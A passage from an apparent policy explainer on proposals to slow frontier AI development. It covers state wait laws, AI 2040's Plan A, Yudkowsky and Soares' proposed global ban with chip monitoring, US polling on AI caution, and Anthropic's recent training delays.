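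A state law also cannot slow a developer in China, and Congress could override it. It may have its best chance of a large effect as a trial of whether regulators can measure the computing power used for research and enforce a wait. If they can, a national law would be easier to design.

### Waiting until 2040, or longer

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a much longer delay, with an international effort to put off superintelligence until about 2040. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was instead a forecast, as its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare. In Plan A, countries cooperate before the United States passes serious regulation of its own, but the group concedes in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

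Starting at home would leave foreign competitors free to carry on. But a country that has already developed ways to inspect its own data centres can show a rival that inspection works and offer to apply the same methods to both countries. The history of arms control supports this advantage.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with international monitoring of powerful computer chips. They suggest a monitoring threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, because nobody knows how little computing power would be enough to build superintelligence. Countries would have to enforce the ban even against states that refused to join, if necessary by destroying a data centre.

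If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, a race with China has no winner and a ban is in both countries' interest. If they are wrong, the ban could deprive people of enormous benefits and might start a war. Their proposal therefore needs much stronger evidence than a 14-day wait does, although it would also prevent much more harm if the danger is real.

Even a delay that ends in 2040 could lead to many deaths. About 62 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028 and prevent a tenth of those deaths, waiting until 2040 would lead to about 75 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, since 1% of the people now alive is about 82 million. If superintelligence could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about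 4.5 points. Many people who fear extinction believe a long delay would reduce the risk by far more.

### What Americans told pollsters

Polls have found wide support for caution, but people's answers depend on the alternative offered. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, paid for that poll. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

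In a Future of Life Institute poll later in 2025, 64% of respondents said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. This goes much further than slowing progress, yet it still had broad support. But the institute campaigns for such a prohibition, and people who agree that AI should be safe may disagree about what would prove it.

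None of these three questions was about accepting a Chinese lead in return for more safety. Most people in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can want both safety and a lead, and separate questions about each don't show which they would give up. The surveys also predate the incidents of summer 2026, which may have made people more cautious.

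### Who has slowed down so far

Anthropic has delayed training one model by at least six weeks and using new models in research by two weeks. According to The Straits Times, it has also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. These are real sacrifices for a company that had just sold shares to the public, although it used part of the time for security work it needed to do anyway.

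The training delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If the speed had exactly doubled, the company would have to stop all work for half the year to return to its old pace. If it stopped for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' progress, by the old standard, in the remaining 46. Its researchers kept working during the delay, so the actual loss was probably smaller.

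Anthropic's delay is a modest version of the test that could help show which game the companies are playing, because outside evaluators can check at least part of what Anthropic does. Its rivals have publicly supported limits, but that alone does not show they will postpone their own training runs.

It is too early to call the test a failure. Anthropic announced the delay only on 30 November, and companies plan large training runs months in advance. A six-week delay may also be too short for rivals to treat as an opportunity or a reason to respond. Better evidence would come from a rival letting in embedded evaluators and naming a training run it was postponing, or from one bringing a run forward while Anthropic waited.
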